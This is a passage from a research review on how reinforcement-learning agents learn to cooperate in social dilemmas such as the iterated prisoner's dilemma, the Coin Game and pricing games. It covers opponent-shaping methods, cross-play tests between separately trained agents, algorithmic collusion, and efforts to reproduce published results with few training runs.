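In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents that can observe their partners learning. A learning-aware agent plays a series of episodes with an independent learner, which updates its policy after each episode. The learning-aware agent remembers the whole series and updates only at the end, so it can learn how its behaviour affects its partner's later policy.

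Meulemans and colleagues' method, COALA-PG, also accounts for the partner's batch size. If the partner learns from B games at once, an action in one game has only about 1/B as much influence on its next update. COALA-PG adds these small effects across the batch and reduces the weight of immediate rewards accordingly. When the researchers trained the same network in the iterated prisoner's dilemma with M-FOS, an earlier method that weights immediate and later rewards differently, all the agents defected. A scaling factor in the update can therefore determine whether agents cooperate.

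The mix of training partners had a similarly large effect. Learning-aware agents trained only against independent learners learned extortion, meaning they got their partners to cooperate more than they did themselves. Learning-aware agents cooperated with each other when their training group also included independent learners, but ended in mutual defection when it didn't. Meulemans and colleagues found this contrast over 32 seeds in an exact version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma.

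"Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients" reports training mixed groups in CleanUp-lite with five seeds. COALA-PG agents earned more with each other than agents trained with the earlier methods did, zapped each other less, and divided the cleaning more equally. When COALA-PG agents trained only with independent learners, they left most of the cleaning to their partners.

These results are good evidence that the method improves cooperation in a game with long sequences of actions. They are weaker evidence of reciprocity, because rewards, cleaning times and zapping rates do not show how an agent would treat a partner that stopped cleaning. The plots show averages and standard deviations, so readers cannot pick out individual successes or failures.

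Meulemans and colleagues also found that LOLA's results in the IPD depend on how many of the opponent's learning steps it anticipates, which is a separate hyperparameter from the look-ahead rate. Agents cooperated when they anticipated few steps, but when they anticipated many, each tried to extort the other and both earned little.

### Inferring a partner's strategy during play

Agents may not need to observe their partners' learning updates. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) returned to the IPD but used recurrent networks with a memory of all 100 rounds of a game. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against simple programs with random one-step strategies, and had to infer from the moves what kind of partner it faced.

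With ten seeds, agents trained by either of two methods converged to cooperation. When Weis and colleagues removed the random programs or told the agents who their partners were, the agents defected. They explain the cooperation in three stages:

1. Varied partners teach an agent to adapt its strategy within a game.
2. Other agents can extort an agent that adapts in this way.
3. When two agents try to extort each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

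Weis and colleagues tested the last stage separately by training agents to extort and then pairing them. They ran A2C, a standard policy-gradient method, with five seeds. The pairs first moved towards cooperation, but some later collapsed into mutual defection, which they attribute to unstable training. In a shorter experiment, the same runs could have counted as successes.

Their other method, PPI, trains a network to predict the game and uses its predictions to choose better actions. In the corresponding experiment, PPI pairs moved towards cooperation without a reported collapse. PPI may be more stable because it retrains its network on data from all earlier phases, but the comparison does not test this feature separately. For A2C, Weis and colleagues searched over five kinds of hyperparameter and reported the best settings. The ten-seed result therefore measures A2C's reliability only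 after tuning.

### Language-model agents

Two studies found that ordinary reinforcement learning leads language models to defect, even though they start with knowledge of human behaviour that might make them cooperate more readily than networks with random weights.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of agents based on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. In the IPD, all five runs ended in mutual defection, with an average reward of 1.00 and no visible variation.

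Their results in two other games show how an average can hide a split:

- In Chicken, each player prefers to go straight while the other swerves, but both do badly if neither swerves. Each of ten runs ended with one player earning about 3 and the other about 1. The average for both players was 2.00, which describes neither player's reward in any run.
- In Stag Hunt, nine of ten runs ended in the worse equilibrium, with a reward of 1, and one ended in the better equilibrium, with a reward of 4. The average was 1.30.

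Garcia Segura and colleagues explain both splits in the text, so readers can work out the outcomes without seeing individual curves. They also trained one agent in each pair to influence the other's learning. In the IPD, this agent learned to exploit its partner, earning 3.96 while the partner earned 0.10, with very little variation over five seeds.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained several open-source models in the IPD and two bargaining games, one of which let the players exchange messages. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy behaviour in all three games. They then used Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method that changes how strongly an agent reinforces each action. The weight on agent 1's action in round t is

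A¹ₜ + βγA²ₜ Σₖ<ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏA¹ₖ.

Here A¹ and A² are the two agents' advantages, which measure how much better than expected a round's actions turned out for each agent. The sum covers agent 1's earlier advantages. The extra term reinforces actions that help agent 2 if agent 1 has recently done well, and actions that hurt agent 2 if agent 1 has done badly. The hyperparameter β sets the strength of this effect, and at β = 0 the rule is ordinary reinforcement learning.

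With this method, agents cooperated with each other and defected against a defector, so they met both requirements for reciprocity. Piche and colleagues also trained the agents on groups of games that shared an environment seed. All games in a group had the same random events, such as the values of the items, so differences in reward came only from the agents' actions. This makes the learning signal less noisy, but the outcome can still depend on the seed of the training run.

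## Pairing agents from different training runs

Two agents that learn together may develop habits that work only with each other. Researchers can check for this by training several pairs with different random seeds, then pairing an agent from one run with an agent from another. Cooperation that depends on such habits should break down in the new pairs, while cooperation should survive if each agent has learned a general way to reciprocate.

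This test is usually called cross-play, while self-play means playing with the original training partner or a copy. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) compared the two in a game where all players share a reward. Some of their agents did much worse with partners from other runs because they had learned very different policies. In a social dilemma, cross-play can also fail because one agent exploits the other.

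The result depends on whether the agents keep learning after researchers re-pair them, because a pair that fails to cooperate at first can then learn to cooperate again. Turning learning off limits the test to what the trained policies can already do.

### Two reciprocators that fail together

Suppose one training run on the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD) produces two Pavlov players and another produces two grim-trigger players. Any two of these players, whether from the same run or different runs, keep cooperating if both start by cooperating and neither makes a mistake. The table shows what happens in each pairing after the first player defects once by mistake. The first letter is the first player's move, and the Pavlov player is the first player in the mixed pair.

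| Round | Two Pavlov players | Two grim-trigger players | Pavlov and grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mistake) | DC | DC | DC |
| 2 | DD | DD | DD |
| 3 | CC | DD | CD |
| 4 | CC | DD | DD |
| 5 | CC | DD | CD |

In the mixed pair, the Pavlov player cooperates after each round of mutual defection, but the grim-trigger player cooperates only after mutual cooperation. The pair therefore alternates between mutual defection and one-sided cooperation. With LOLA's payoffs, the Pavlov player averages −2.5 per round and the grim-trigger player −1. Full cooperation also pays −1, so the breakdown in cooperation would not be visible from the grim-trigger player's score alone.

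The pair recovers only if the grim-trigger player cooperates by mistake in a round when the Pavlov player is also cooperating. If each player makes the wrong move 1% of the time, both players in the mixed pair cooperate in about 20% of rounds over a long game, compared with 96% for two Pavlov players and 0.5% for two grim-trigger players.

A failure in cross-play therefore does not prove that the agents cannot reciprocate, since both agents here do. Without mistakes, the mixed pair cooperates only if it starts from mutual cooperation, whereas two Pavlov players reach mutual cooperation from any of the four starting outcomes.

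Cooperation between agents from different runs can also be misleading, because two unconditional cooperators would get the same result without reciprocating. Researchers therefore still need to test how each agent responds to defection.

### Pricing agents with new rivals

Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2021), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, applied the test to Q-learners in a pricing game. They trained 250 pairs at each of eight cost levels. Each firm chose among 20 prices and saw both firms' prices from the previous round. Training ended once neither firm's preferred action had changed for 100,000 rounds, which took more than two million rounds on average.

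A context here is the combination of seed and costs. In a training context, a firm plays the rival it learned with. In a testing context, it plays a firm from another run, starting from random prices and without exploring. A collusion index based on profits measures cooperation, with 0 at the competitive level and 1 when the firms earn the highest possible joint profit.

| Rival | Learning | When measured | Collusion index |
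|---|---|---|---|
| Training partner | Finished | After training | 0.70 to 0.87, depending on costs |
| Same costs, different seed | Off | First 1,000 rounds | About 0 |
| Same costs, different seed | Off | After prices settled | About 0 |
| Same costs, different seed | On | First 1,000 rounds | Above 0 |
| Same costs, different seed | On | After policies settled | Relatively high |
| Different costs | Off | First 1,000 rounds | 72% lower on average than in training |

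Pairing firms whose training runs differed only in random seed eliminated their extra profits, and letting them play longer with learning off did not restore those profits. Collusion seemed to fall less when the rival also had different costs, but the remaining profits went mainly to the firm with lower costs, so the higher collusion index in those pairings is weak evidence of cooperation.

Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute the breakdown to overfitting, meaning that each policy had become too specific to its training rival. They traced where pairs of policies ended up from every possible combination of starting prices. In one example, two pairs had settled on the same high price in training. The first pair returned to it from any starting point, while the second could end up at any of several prices. When they paired a firm from one run with a firm from the other, the new pair also had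 several possible endpoints, none of which was the high price from training.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the test on a larger scale, with 1,024 trained pairs and 15 possible prices. They calculated the index from prices instead of profits. It averaged 0.669 between training partners and 0.134 across 2,000 random pairings, a drop of 80%. The average was still only 0.138 when they re-paired firms whose original pairs had settled on the same price, so disagreement about which price to charge does not explain the drop.

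They also paired each agent with a scripted grim-trigger firm, which started with a high price and switched permanently to competitive pricing once undercut. Of the 2,048 agents, 77% undercut this firm within four rounds, so they failed to cooperate even with a partner that was ready to cooperate.

Limited experience helps explain this. With 15 prices, the previous round has 225 possible outcomes. As exploration declines, a pair visits only a few of them, so the agents learn little about how to respond to the rest. A new partner can easily lead an agent into these unfamiliar outcomes. In the IPD, the previous round has only four possible outcomes, so an agent that explores can learn a response to each much more easily. Cooperation in simpler games may therefore depend less on the particular partner than the large drop in pricing games suggests.

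### What continued learning changes

When Eschenbaum and colleagues let the firms keep updating their policies without exploring, collusion returned, but only after a long time. Their test with rivals with different costs gave a similar result. By the end, each firm's average profit was 65% to 88% of the way from the competitive level to the fully collusive level.

Earlier pricing experiments by Calvano and colleagues (2020) showed the same pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso report that re-pairing in those experiments reduced the firms' profit gain from 85% to about 20%, before further learning partly restored it. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* that collusion took roughly 40,000 rounds to re-emerge in earlier work.

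Luo and colleagues gave re-paired Q-learners only 10,000 rounds and varied both their learning rates and the kind of pretrained policy they started with. They then looked for equilibria, in which neither firm could earn more by choosing a different combination of learning rate and starting policy. When both firms had a cost of 1, they reached about 70% of full collusion in one equilibrium and about 50% in another.

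Much of the recovery could have come from learning anew rather than from the pretrained policies, since pairs that started from random policies, with a learning rate of 0.5, reached about 65% in the same number of rounds. All these agents began with optimistic value estimates, and collusion was weaker when Luo and colleagues made the estimates pessimistic. Without any adaptation, independently trained agents could earn less than under competitive pricing.

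### High prices without reciprocity

Eschenbaum and colleagues retrained the firms so that each saw only its own last price, not its rival's, which left much less information to overfit to. Without further learning, re-paired firms then had almost the same collusion index as training partners, although the index was high only at some cost levels, mainly the higher ones. Letting the firms continue to learn after re-pairing made the results worse.

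These firms pass the cross-play test, but they cannot reciprocate. With learning off, a firm that observes only its own last price charges the same sequence of prices whatever its rival does, so it cannot punish undercutting. This is also why its prices stay high when it is paired with a new rival. A rival that kept learning could discover that the firm does not respond and exploit that.

### Cooperation that survives re-pairing

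LOLA agents do better in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients and one-step memory, then paired agents from separate runs. All the new pairs cooperated. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that LOLA with tabular policies and well-chosen learning rates reaches tit-for-tat every time. If every run produces nearly the same strategy, changing partners makes little difference. Stastny and colleagues had tuned their settings for good results between training partners, so their finding applies to tuned LOLA.

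Cooperation typically survived in the Coin Game as well, but it often failed in a repeated game with two ways to cooperate. In that game, each player chooses B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. Different LOLA runs settled on different options, so some re-paired agents failed to match. Exploitation doesn't explain these failures, since neither agent could gain from a mismatch.

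Lee and colleagues found that DUOS, the agent that keeps changing its policy during play, learned to cooperate in the IPD with agents from other training seeds. Training produces a rule for updating a policy. Each test starts both players with new random policies, and they play 50 matches of 20 rounds, updating after each match. In self-play, both players cooperated 93.4% of the time over all rounds, including the early ones, compared with the 99.8% mentioned earlier for the final rounds. The learning curves were similar when Lee and colleagues paired rules from different training seeds. They did not report a separate average for these pairs, but the average over same-seed and cross-seed pairs together was 2.93 points per round, where full cooperation gives 3.

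The DUOS players reached cooperation within 1,000 rounds, far faster than the re-paired pricing agents, but in a much smaller game. Eschenbaum and colleagues also tested finished policies, while Lee and colleagues tested whether independently trained learning rules lead new policies to cooperate.

DUOS was also trained directly to cooperate with itself. Self-play made up 40% of its initial training and 30% of its later training, and in those games Lee and colleagues gave both players the average of their two rewards. Defecting against a cooperator would earn 5 points in the ordinary game but only 2.5 under this rule, less than the 3 points for mutual cooperation. The result is good evidence that cooperation learned in this way extends to other seeds, but it does not show that agents rewarded only for their own payoffs would learn to cooperate with agents they had not trained with.

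### Shared designs and reused agents

Agents trained from different seeds still share their algorithm, network architecture and hyperparameters. They may cooperate with each other because of these similarities but fail to cooperate with an agent built by another team.

Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, found that a single hyperparameter, the entropy coefficient, had a very large effect on cross-play scores in games where all agents share the same reward. This coefficient determines how strongly training favours random behaviour. They also proved that, for tabular policies, a high enough coefficient makes training converge to the same pair of policies from every starting point, so agents from different seeds play together as well as agents trained together.

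A stricter test pairs agents from different implementations of an algorithm. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of one algorithm by varying details such as the network architecture, weight initialisation and discount factor. They kept the 11 versions that scored well in self-play, each trained with eight seeds. Agents averaged 4.89 points when paired across seeds of the same version and 4.85 when paired across versions.

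This suggests that pairing different seeds can be a reasonable substitute for pairing different implementations. But Wolski and colleagues tested only one fully cooperative game and an algorithm designed to help agents coordinate with strangers. Differences between agents may matter more in social dilemmas. In Grondin and colleagues' pricing experiments, a difference in exploration settings was enough to disrupt collusion.

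Cross-play also produces many results from few training runs. Ten agents, one from each of ten runs, form 45 different pairs, but these are not 45 independent observations. If one agent defects against everyone, it prevents mutual cooperation in nine of the 45 pairs, or 20%, although only 10% of the runs produced such an agent. Wolski and colleagues encountered a similar problem when three of the eight seeds for one version were noticeably weaker than the rest. If all eight play each other, 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one weak agent.

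Wolski and colleagues therefore used each seed in only one pairing per version when estimating the uncertainty of their averages. Ten runs then provide five independent pairings. Even if all five cooperate, the true success rate could be as low as about 48%, by the earlier calculation for five successful runs. Lee and colleagues trained DUOS with five seeds, which give ten cross-seed combinations but only two pairings with no seed in common. They simulated 128 sets of matches for each combination, which makes each average more precise but does not add independently trained rules.

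## Attempts to reproduce published results

To test whether a published result can be reproduced, another team has to train the agents again, preferably with new seeds. Cross-play doesn't test this, because it only shows whether agents from different runs of the same code can cooperate with each other. If the new results differ from the published ones, the cause may be unlucky seeds, a setting the original paper left out, or a programming error by either team.

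### A programming error in LOLA's Coin Game

In the Coin Game as Foerster and colleagues described it, two players who reach a coin at the same time both collect it. Zhao and colleagues report that the published code instead always gave the coin to the red player in such ties. They say this and other bugs make LOLA's original Coin Game results irreproducible.

The error changes the incentives. Suppose both players reach a red coin at the same time, and later a blue one. Under the intended rule, each player gains 1 point per coin and loses 2 points because the other took the coin of its colour, so both finish with zero. With the error, red alone collects both coins and finishes with +2, while blue finishes with −2. Red also loses fewer of its own coins to blue, so it has less reason to cooperate.

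Foerster, who led the LOLA study, co-authored the paper by Zhao and colleagues that corrected the game. LOLA agents learned to defect in the corrected game, but this does not show how much the bug contributed to the original result, because Zhao and colleagues also used a different method of estimating LOLA's gradient, shorter games, and a larger recurrent network of another type.

The bug does not affect LOLA's results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), which have held up better. Zhao and colleagues note that LOLA-DiCE, a later version of the method, replicated the original results for sampled gradients with tabular policies. Foerster worked on both versions, so the replication was not independent.

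### Checks before a tournament

Lee and colleagues made the broadest set of reproduction attempts because they wanted to enter existing methods in a tournament against their own agent, DUOS. They first tested whether their versions of these methods matched the published results with new seeds. They report writing down every check and its pass rule before running it, except for one follow-up test of COALA-PG.

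Besides LOLA and POLA, they checked six methods:

- M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) treats a series of games against a learning opponent as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next game. It learns which choices earn the most over the whole series, including those that pay off only through their effect on the opponent's learning.
- SHAPER, which Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, introduced, simplifies M-FOS. A single recurrent network plays all the games and keeps its memory from one game to the next.
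- LOQA agents try to change the values that the opponent assigns to its actions, for example by defecting after a defection so that defecting becomes less attractive.
- Advantage Alignment, from Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, favours helping the opponent only when the agent itself has recently done well.
- The Reciprocator, from Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, keeps a running balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it. It gets an extra reward for helping the partner when the balance is positive and for harming the partner when it is negative.
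- COALA-PG, described earlier, trains an agent over a series of games in which it can observe its partner learning.

The table lists the main checks. Where it shows no pass criterion, the researchers compared their own results with the published results without setting one.

| Method | What the check measured | Bar | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA, exact gradients | IPD payoffs of LOLA pairs and of independent learners | None (published: −1.06 and −1.98) | −1.04 and −1.98 | Match |
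| Outer POLA | Agreement with the original code and published IPD results | None | Within 10⁻⁹ of the code; results reproduced | Match |
| M-FOS | IPD payoffs of M-FOS and of an independent learner | −0.51 ± 0.1 and −2.14 ± 0.2 | About −0.48 and −2.18 in both runs | Pass |
| M-FOS | Coin Game returns of M-FOS and of an independent learner | At least 33.2 and at most −18.5 in 2 of 3 runs | 70.9 and −75.0; 2 of 3 runs | Pass, stronger than published |
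| M-FOS, self-play version | Coin Game return | At least 15.4 in 2 of 3 runs | 8.7, 14.4 and 22.4 | Fail |
| SHAPER | IPD payoff against an independent learner | 3.15 | 2.97 | Fail |
| COALA-PG | Return after training only with independent learners | 0.40 | 1.38 and 1.40 | Pass |
| COALA-PG | Recovery of the published result for mixed training groups | 0.5 | 0.035 | Fail |
| Reciprocator, published formula | Influence on the partner in the IPD | 5 of 8 runs | 0 of 8 | Fail |
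| Reciprocator, released code | Influence on the partner in the IPD | 5 of 8 runs | 8 of 8 | Pass |
| LOQA, paper's settings | Policy like tit-for-tat in the IPD | 2 of 3 runs | 1 of 3 | Fail |
| LOQA, released code's settings | Policy like tit-for-tat in the IPD | 2 of 3 runs | 0 of 3 | Fail |
| Advantage Alignment | Policy like tit-for-tat in the IPD | Minimum or maximum cooperation after each outcome | 0 of 6 runs | Fail |

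M-FOS also passed checks in Chicken, and both M-FOS and SHAPER passed checks in Matching Pennies, where one player wins what the other loses.

The LOLA and outer POLA results are good evidence that two separate teams can get the same outcome from the same update rule. Both use exact gradients and small policies, so sampling noise cannot make the results differ.

### Exploitation reproduced better than cooperation

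M-FOS passed Lee and colleagues' check in the iterated prisoner's dilemma by exploiting an independent learner. It earned more than the −1 per round that mutual cooperation gives, while the learner earned less than the −2 that mutual defection gives. Khan and colleagues had found much the same when they reran M-FOS in a fixed-length version of the game, where it earned −0.6 and the learner −2.3. Three of M-FOS's designers took part in that earlier study, so Lee and colleagues' result is the more independent confirmation.

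M-FOS's high score in the Coin Game is weaker evidence than it may seem that the method can influence an opponent's learning. Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent could hold back a new learner simply by reaching every coin first. They also found that an agent without memory did about as well as SHAPER, because the positions of players and coins often reveal what has just happened. For this reason, they consider the Coin Game a poor test of opponent shaping.

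Results about cooperation between learning agents were harder to reproduce. In the self-play version of M-FOS, two separately initialised agents play each other more and more often as training proceeds. This version narrowly failed its Coin Game check. The three runs averaged 15.2 against a threshold of 15.4, and one of the two that failed scored 14.4. Lee and colleagues ran the original code, so the failure cannot be due to an error in rewriting it. They later trained the method in their own version of the Coin Game, without a pass rule, and got 30.0, 26.0 and −3.5. The third run's much lower score suggests that the outcome depends strongly on the seed.

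Lee and colleagues could not reproduce the cooperation that Meulemans and colleagues had found with COALA-PG in mixed training groups, although their agents learned to influence independent learners even faster than the published ones. They had used fewer optimiser steps per iteration than the paper, but a follow-up with the paper's number also failed. The original COALA-PG code has not been released, so they could not compare their version with it to find the cause.

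### What a few runs can rule out

LOQA succeeded in 1 of 3 runs with the paper's settings. The exact 95% interval for its success rate is about 1% to 91%, so the method could work almost always or almost never with these settings. It succeeded in 0 of 3 runs with the released code's settings, for which the 95% interval still extends up to 71%.

A check that requires two successes in three runs will often give the wrong result. A method that works in 70% of runs will fail it about 22% of the time, and one that works in only 30% of runs will pass it about 22% of the time. M-FOS passed its Coin Game check with two successes in three runs, while LOQA failed with one in three, so their results differed by only one run.

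The LOQA check was also stricter than the published claim. Aghajohari and colleagues wrote that a LOQA agent can reach a policy similar to tit-for-tat, and their figure shows one such agent's cooperation probabilities. They did not say how often this happens in the IPD, so one success in three runs does not contradict them.

When training stops may also matter. Aghajohari and colleagues observed that LOQA agents eventually cooperate so consistently that they get little practice responding to defection and become less likely to retaliate. Training for too long can therefore move a policy away from tit-for-tat. The paper reports 4,500 training iterations in the text but 7,000 in the figure's caption, so a team trying to reproduce the result could stop at the wrong point.

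More runs would settle much of this uncertainty with little computation. Aghajohari and colleagues estimate that training for 4,500 iterations takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor, so 20 runs would take five hours. They also published their code and the ten seeds they used, 42 to 51. If those seeds produced the published policy and ten new ones mostly did not, luck would be the likely explanation. If neither set produced it, the released code or its settings would probably differ from those used for the figure.

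### Advantage Alignment and the missing payoffs

Bad luck is a less convincing explanation for the failure to reproduce Advantage Alignment. Zero successes in six runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 46%. But Duque and colleagues report that their agents consistently learned a policy resembling tit-for-tat, and they averaged their results over ten seeds. If all ten runs succeeded, the true rate was probably at least 69%. At that rate, six failures in a row would have a probability below 0.1%, so the two teams' experiments probably differed in some way.

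The payoffs may have differed between the two studies, because Duque and colleagues did not state theirs in the paper. Lee and colleagues used LOLA's payoffs in three runs, which was a reasonable guess because several members of Duque's team had used them for LOQA. In the other three runs, they added 1.5 to every payoff.

Adding a constant to the payoffs is a limited test, because it leaves the incentives unchanged and cancels out of the advantages once the agent has learned what rewards to expect. Multiplying the payoffs would have a larger effect. The ordinary part of the update contains one advantage, while the part that influences the opponent contains a product of two. If every payoff doubles, the first part doubles and the second quadruples, which is equivalent to doubling β, the weight on the second part. Duque and colleagues set β to 0.3 in the IPD. If their payoffs were on a different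 scale from LOLA's, Lee and colleagues' agents gave the wrong relative weight to influencing their opponents.

The formula is another possible source of error. Duque and colleagues give one version in the main text, which discounts the agent's earlier advantages, and another in an appendix, which weights them all equally and divides by the number of rounds. In the last of the game's 16 rounds, the main-text formula gives the agent's most recent advantage about 4.4 times the weight of its first one. They used the appendix version because it worked better in practice, but their list of settings includes a discount factor for this part of the update, although the appendix formula has none. The text also describes the agents as remembering the whole game, while the figure's caption mentions only one step of history.

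Lee and colleagues could not check the original code to resolve these questions because none had been released for the IPD experiment. They first adapted code that the original team had written for other games, but this did not reproduce the result. They then rebuilt Advantage Alignment on LOQA's code and ran the six checks in the table. An undetected problem in LOQA's code could have affected both methods, so their failures may not be independent.

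Piche and colleagues used Advantage Alignment to train language models that cooperate. Their result shows that the idea can work outside small networks, but it does not resolve the disagreement about whether small networks learn tit-for-tat in the original experiment.

### Published descriptions and released code

The Reciprocator succeeded in all 8 runs of the released code and in none of the 8 runs of the version described in the paper. At 95% confidence, its success rate is at least 63% with the released code and at most 37% with the paper's version. If the version made no difference and eight successes fell at random among the 16 runs, the chance that all eight would come from the released code is 1 in 12,870.

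The published formula multiplies the running balance by the effect of the current action on the partner's expected return, and the agent adds the product to its ordinary reward. A team that implemented this formula would have concluded that the method does not work. Both versions ran in the same IPD check, so the game cannot explain the difference.

Lee and colleagues also found discrepancies between papers and code for other methods. Some concern settings that readers might consider minor.

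| Method and game | Paper | Released code or configuration | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-FOS, Matching Pennies | Learning rate of 0.0002 | Learning rate of 0.002 | 0.134 with the paper's rate, 0.194 with the code's; published result 0.20 |
| SHAPER, IPD | 25 memory units, 5,000 generations, learning rate of 0.01 | 16 memory units, 1,000 generations, learning rate of 0.1 | No comparison reported |
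| LOQA, IPD | Settings listed in the paper | Settings in the code | 1 of 3 runs, 0 of 3 runs |
| Reciprocator, IPD | Published formula | Different implementation | 0 of 8 runs, 8 of 8 runs |

The learning rate in the code explains nearly all of the gap between the first M-FOS rerun and the published result. The LOQA results do not show that the paper's settings are better, because a difference between 1 of 3 and 0 of 3 could easily be chance. Aghajohari and colleagues' paper also gives two different discount factors for the Coin Game, 0.7 in the text and 0.96 in the list of settings.

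Released code can be less reliable than the paper it accompanies. The LOLA paper described the intended rule for the Coin Game, but the code contained an error. Researchers who copied the code would have reproduced the bug, so agreement between their results and the original ones would have been misleading.

### Changes to the game

SHAPER's failure is weak evidence against the published result, because Lee and colleagues tested it in a different format. Khan and colleagues trained SHAPER over series of 100 games with 100 rounds each. It earned −0.1 per round against an independent learner that got −2.8, which is almost complete exploitation on LOLA's payoff scale. Lee and colleagues' tournament used 50 games of 20 rounds and different payoffs.

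Lee and colleagues therefore measured how well SHAPER could adapt to the shorter format. A model trained in the original format earned 3.63 there but only 2.67 in the tournament's format. They required new models trained in the shorter format to earn 3.15, halfway between these scores. The new models averaged 2.97, recovering about 31% of the loss instead of the required 50%. One of the three runs passed. The researchers had trained for the 1,000 generations in the configuration file, and the 5,000 listed in the paper might have produced a better result. They entered SHAPER in the tournament anyway and noted the failed check.

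In their Coin Game check of the Reciprocator, Lee and colleagues measured how often an independent learner collected coins of its own colour when it played with one. To pass, the share had to be at least 0.52 in three of four runs and average at least 0.56. All four runs reached 0.52, and the average was 0.617. But they also trained two pairs of independent learners without a Reciprocator, and one pair reached 0.531. They called the check uninformative because a run could pass the 0.52 threshold without the method.

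Duque and colleagues describe another version of the Coin Game, in which a player loses 3 points instead of the usual 2 when the other player takes its coin. If both players take every coin they can, each loses an average of a quarter of a point per coin, whereas they break even with the usual penalty. Cooperation is therefore more valuable in this version, and scores from the two games are not directly comparable.

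### When the checkers are competitors

Lee and colleagues had a stake in the outcome, because they could leave methods that failed out of a tournament that included their own. They excluded LOQA and Advantage Alignment, and DUOS finished first overall among the methods that played all five games. Researchers also have more reason to keep looking for a mistake when their own method fails than when a rival's does.

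Their other choices make deliberate bias unlikely. They fixed the pass rules in advance, used the Reciprocator's released code when its formula failed, and adopted the learning rate that made M-FOS stronger. Their M-FOS agent in the Coin Game also did better than the published one. The more serious weakness is that the exclusions were based on a small number of runs.

Tournament rankings can mislead when the organisers could only partly reproduce a method. Lee and colleagues' version of COALA-PG came last of nine in the IPD, but they had trained it only with independent learners because the mixed-group version failed. Its rank is therefore weak evidence of how the original agents would have done.

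Designers of a new method face the same conflict of interest when they rerun older ones. Aghajohari and colleagues compared LOQA with POLA and M-FOS on larger Coin Game grids, with three seeds per method. All the LOQA runs reached a "strong" standard on grids up to 6×6, and two of three did at 7×7. No POLA or M-FOS run reached it on any grid larger than 3×3.

Aghajohari and colleagues chose that standard after seeing that LOQA scored much higher than the others on large grids. They kept the settings recommended in the public code for POLA and M-FOS at every grid size, but increased LOQA's batch size to reduce noise. LOQA's advantage may well be real, since POLA had up to ten hours of training and LOQA only two. But the experiment does not show how well the older methods would perform if tuned for larger grids.

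When LOQA's designers reran POLA on the usual 3×3 grid, the POLA agents again lost almost nothing to a program that always defects, which supports the original claim. None of the designers had worked on POLA or had a stake in its success, so this is one of the more credible confirmations that a neural network can learn to withhold cooperation from a defector.

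## How many runs studies use and how they summarise them

Lee and colleagues' check of LOQA used three runs and settled little, and many original claims about learned cooperation are based on only a few more runs. The table gives run counts for a selection of studies.

| Study | Game | Training runs per setting | Choice of settings | Main summary | What readers see of single runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
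| Foerster and colleagues, 2017 | IPD | 50 | States values, describes no search | Average, standard deviation | Every final policy |
| Foerster and colleagues, 2017 | Coin Game | 10 | States values, describes no search | Average, standard error | Nothing |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2022 | IPD, one-step memory | 20 | Search for the highest success rate | Success rate, average policy | Share that succeed |
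| Zhao and colleagues, 2022 | IPD, full memory | 10 | Search for LOLA, less tuning for POLA | Average, 95% interval | Nothing |
| Schaefer, 2023 | IPD | 100 | Every point of a grid | Share of cooperative pairs | Share that succeed |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | IPD, Matching Pennies | 5 | Search over network size and other settings | Average, standard deviation | Nothing |
| Meulemans and colleagues, 2024 | IPD with sampled games, CleanUp-lite | 5 | Sweep on three other seeds | Average, standard deviation | Nothing |
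| Ye, 2025 | Pricing | 1,000 | Main setting plus variations | Share of runs with each pricing pattern | Share with each pattern |
| Weng and Lee, 2026 | Prisoner's dilemma among 900 agents | 30 | Sweep over exploration and payoffs | Average cooperation rate | Nothing |
| Lee and colleagues, 2026 | IPD | 5 | Rival methods at their published settings | Average, 95% interval | Nothing |

The number of runs depends mostly on how much compute training takes. Researchers who use Q-tables can do 100 or 1,000 runs per setting, and Calvano and colleagues (2020) also did 1,000 in their pricing experiments. Those who train recurrent networks often do only five or ten, although random starting weights add another source of variation in the outcome.

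Conference checklists do little to change this. The one that Zhao and colleagues completed has an item on whether the paper reports error bars, but none on how many runs the bars cover or whether those runs ended differently. A paper can satisfy that item by reporting an average with error bars, without disclosing that several runs failed.

### Training runs and test games

A trained agent can play many test games in the time it takes to train another agent. Papers sometimes use "seeds" to mean both repeated test games and repeated training runs, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

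Khan and colleagues report averages "across 100 seeds" for SHAPER in three games played on a grid, one of them a version of the IPD. The seeds are almost certainly test trials, in which trained agents with fixed weights met new learning partners, rather than separate training runs. Training took about five days on eight graphics processors, so 100 training runs of one method would have occupied all 64 of the team's processors for about two months.

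Suppose that a method succeeds in 60% of training runs. A researcher who trains one agent and tests it 100 times will see cooperation in nearly all the tests or in almost none, and the error bar will be tiny either way. With n training runs and m test games for each, the variance of the overall average is

σ²_train/n + σ²_test/(nm).

More test games reduce only the second term. Reducing the first, which measures how much trained agents differ from one another, requires more training runs.

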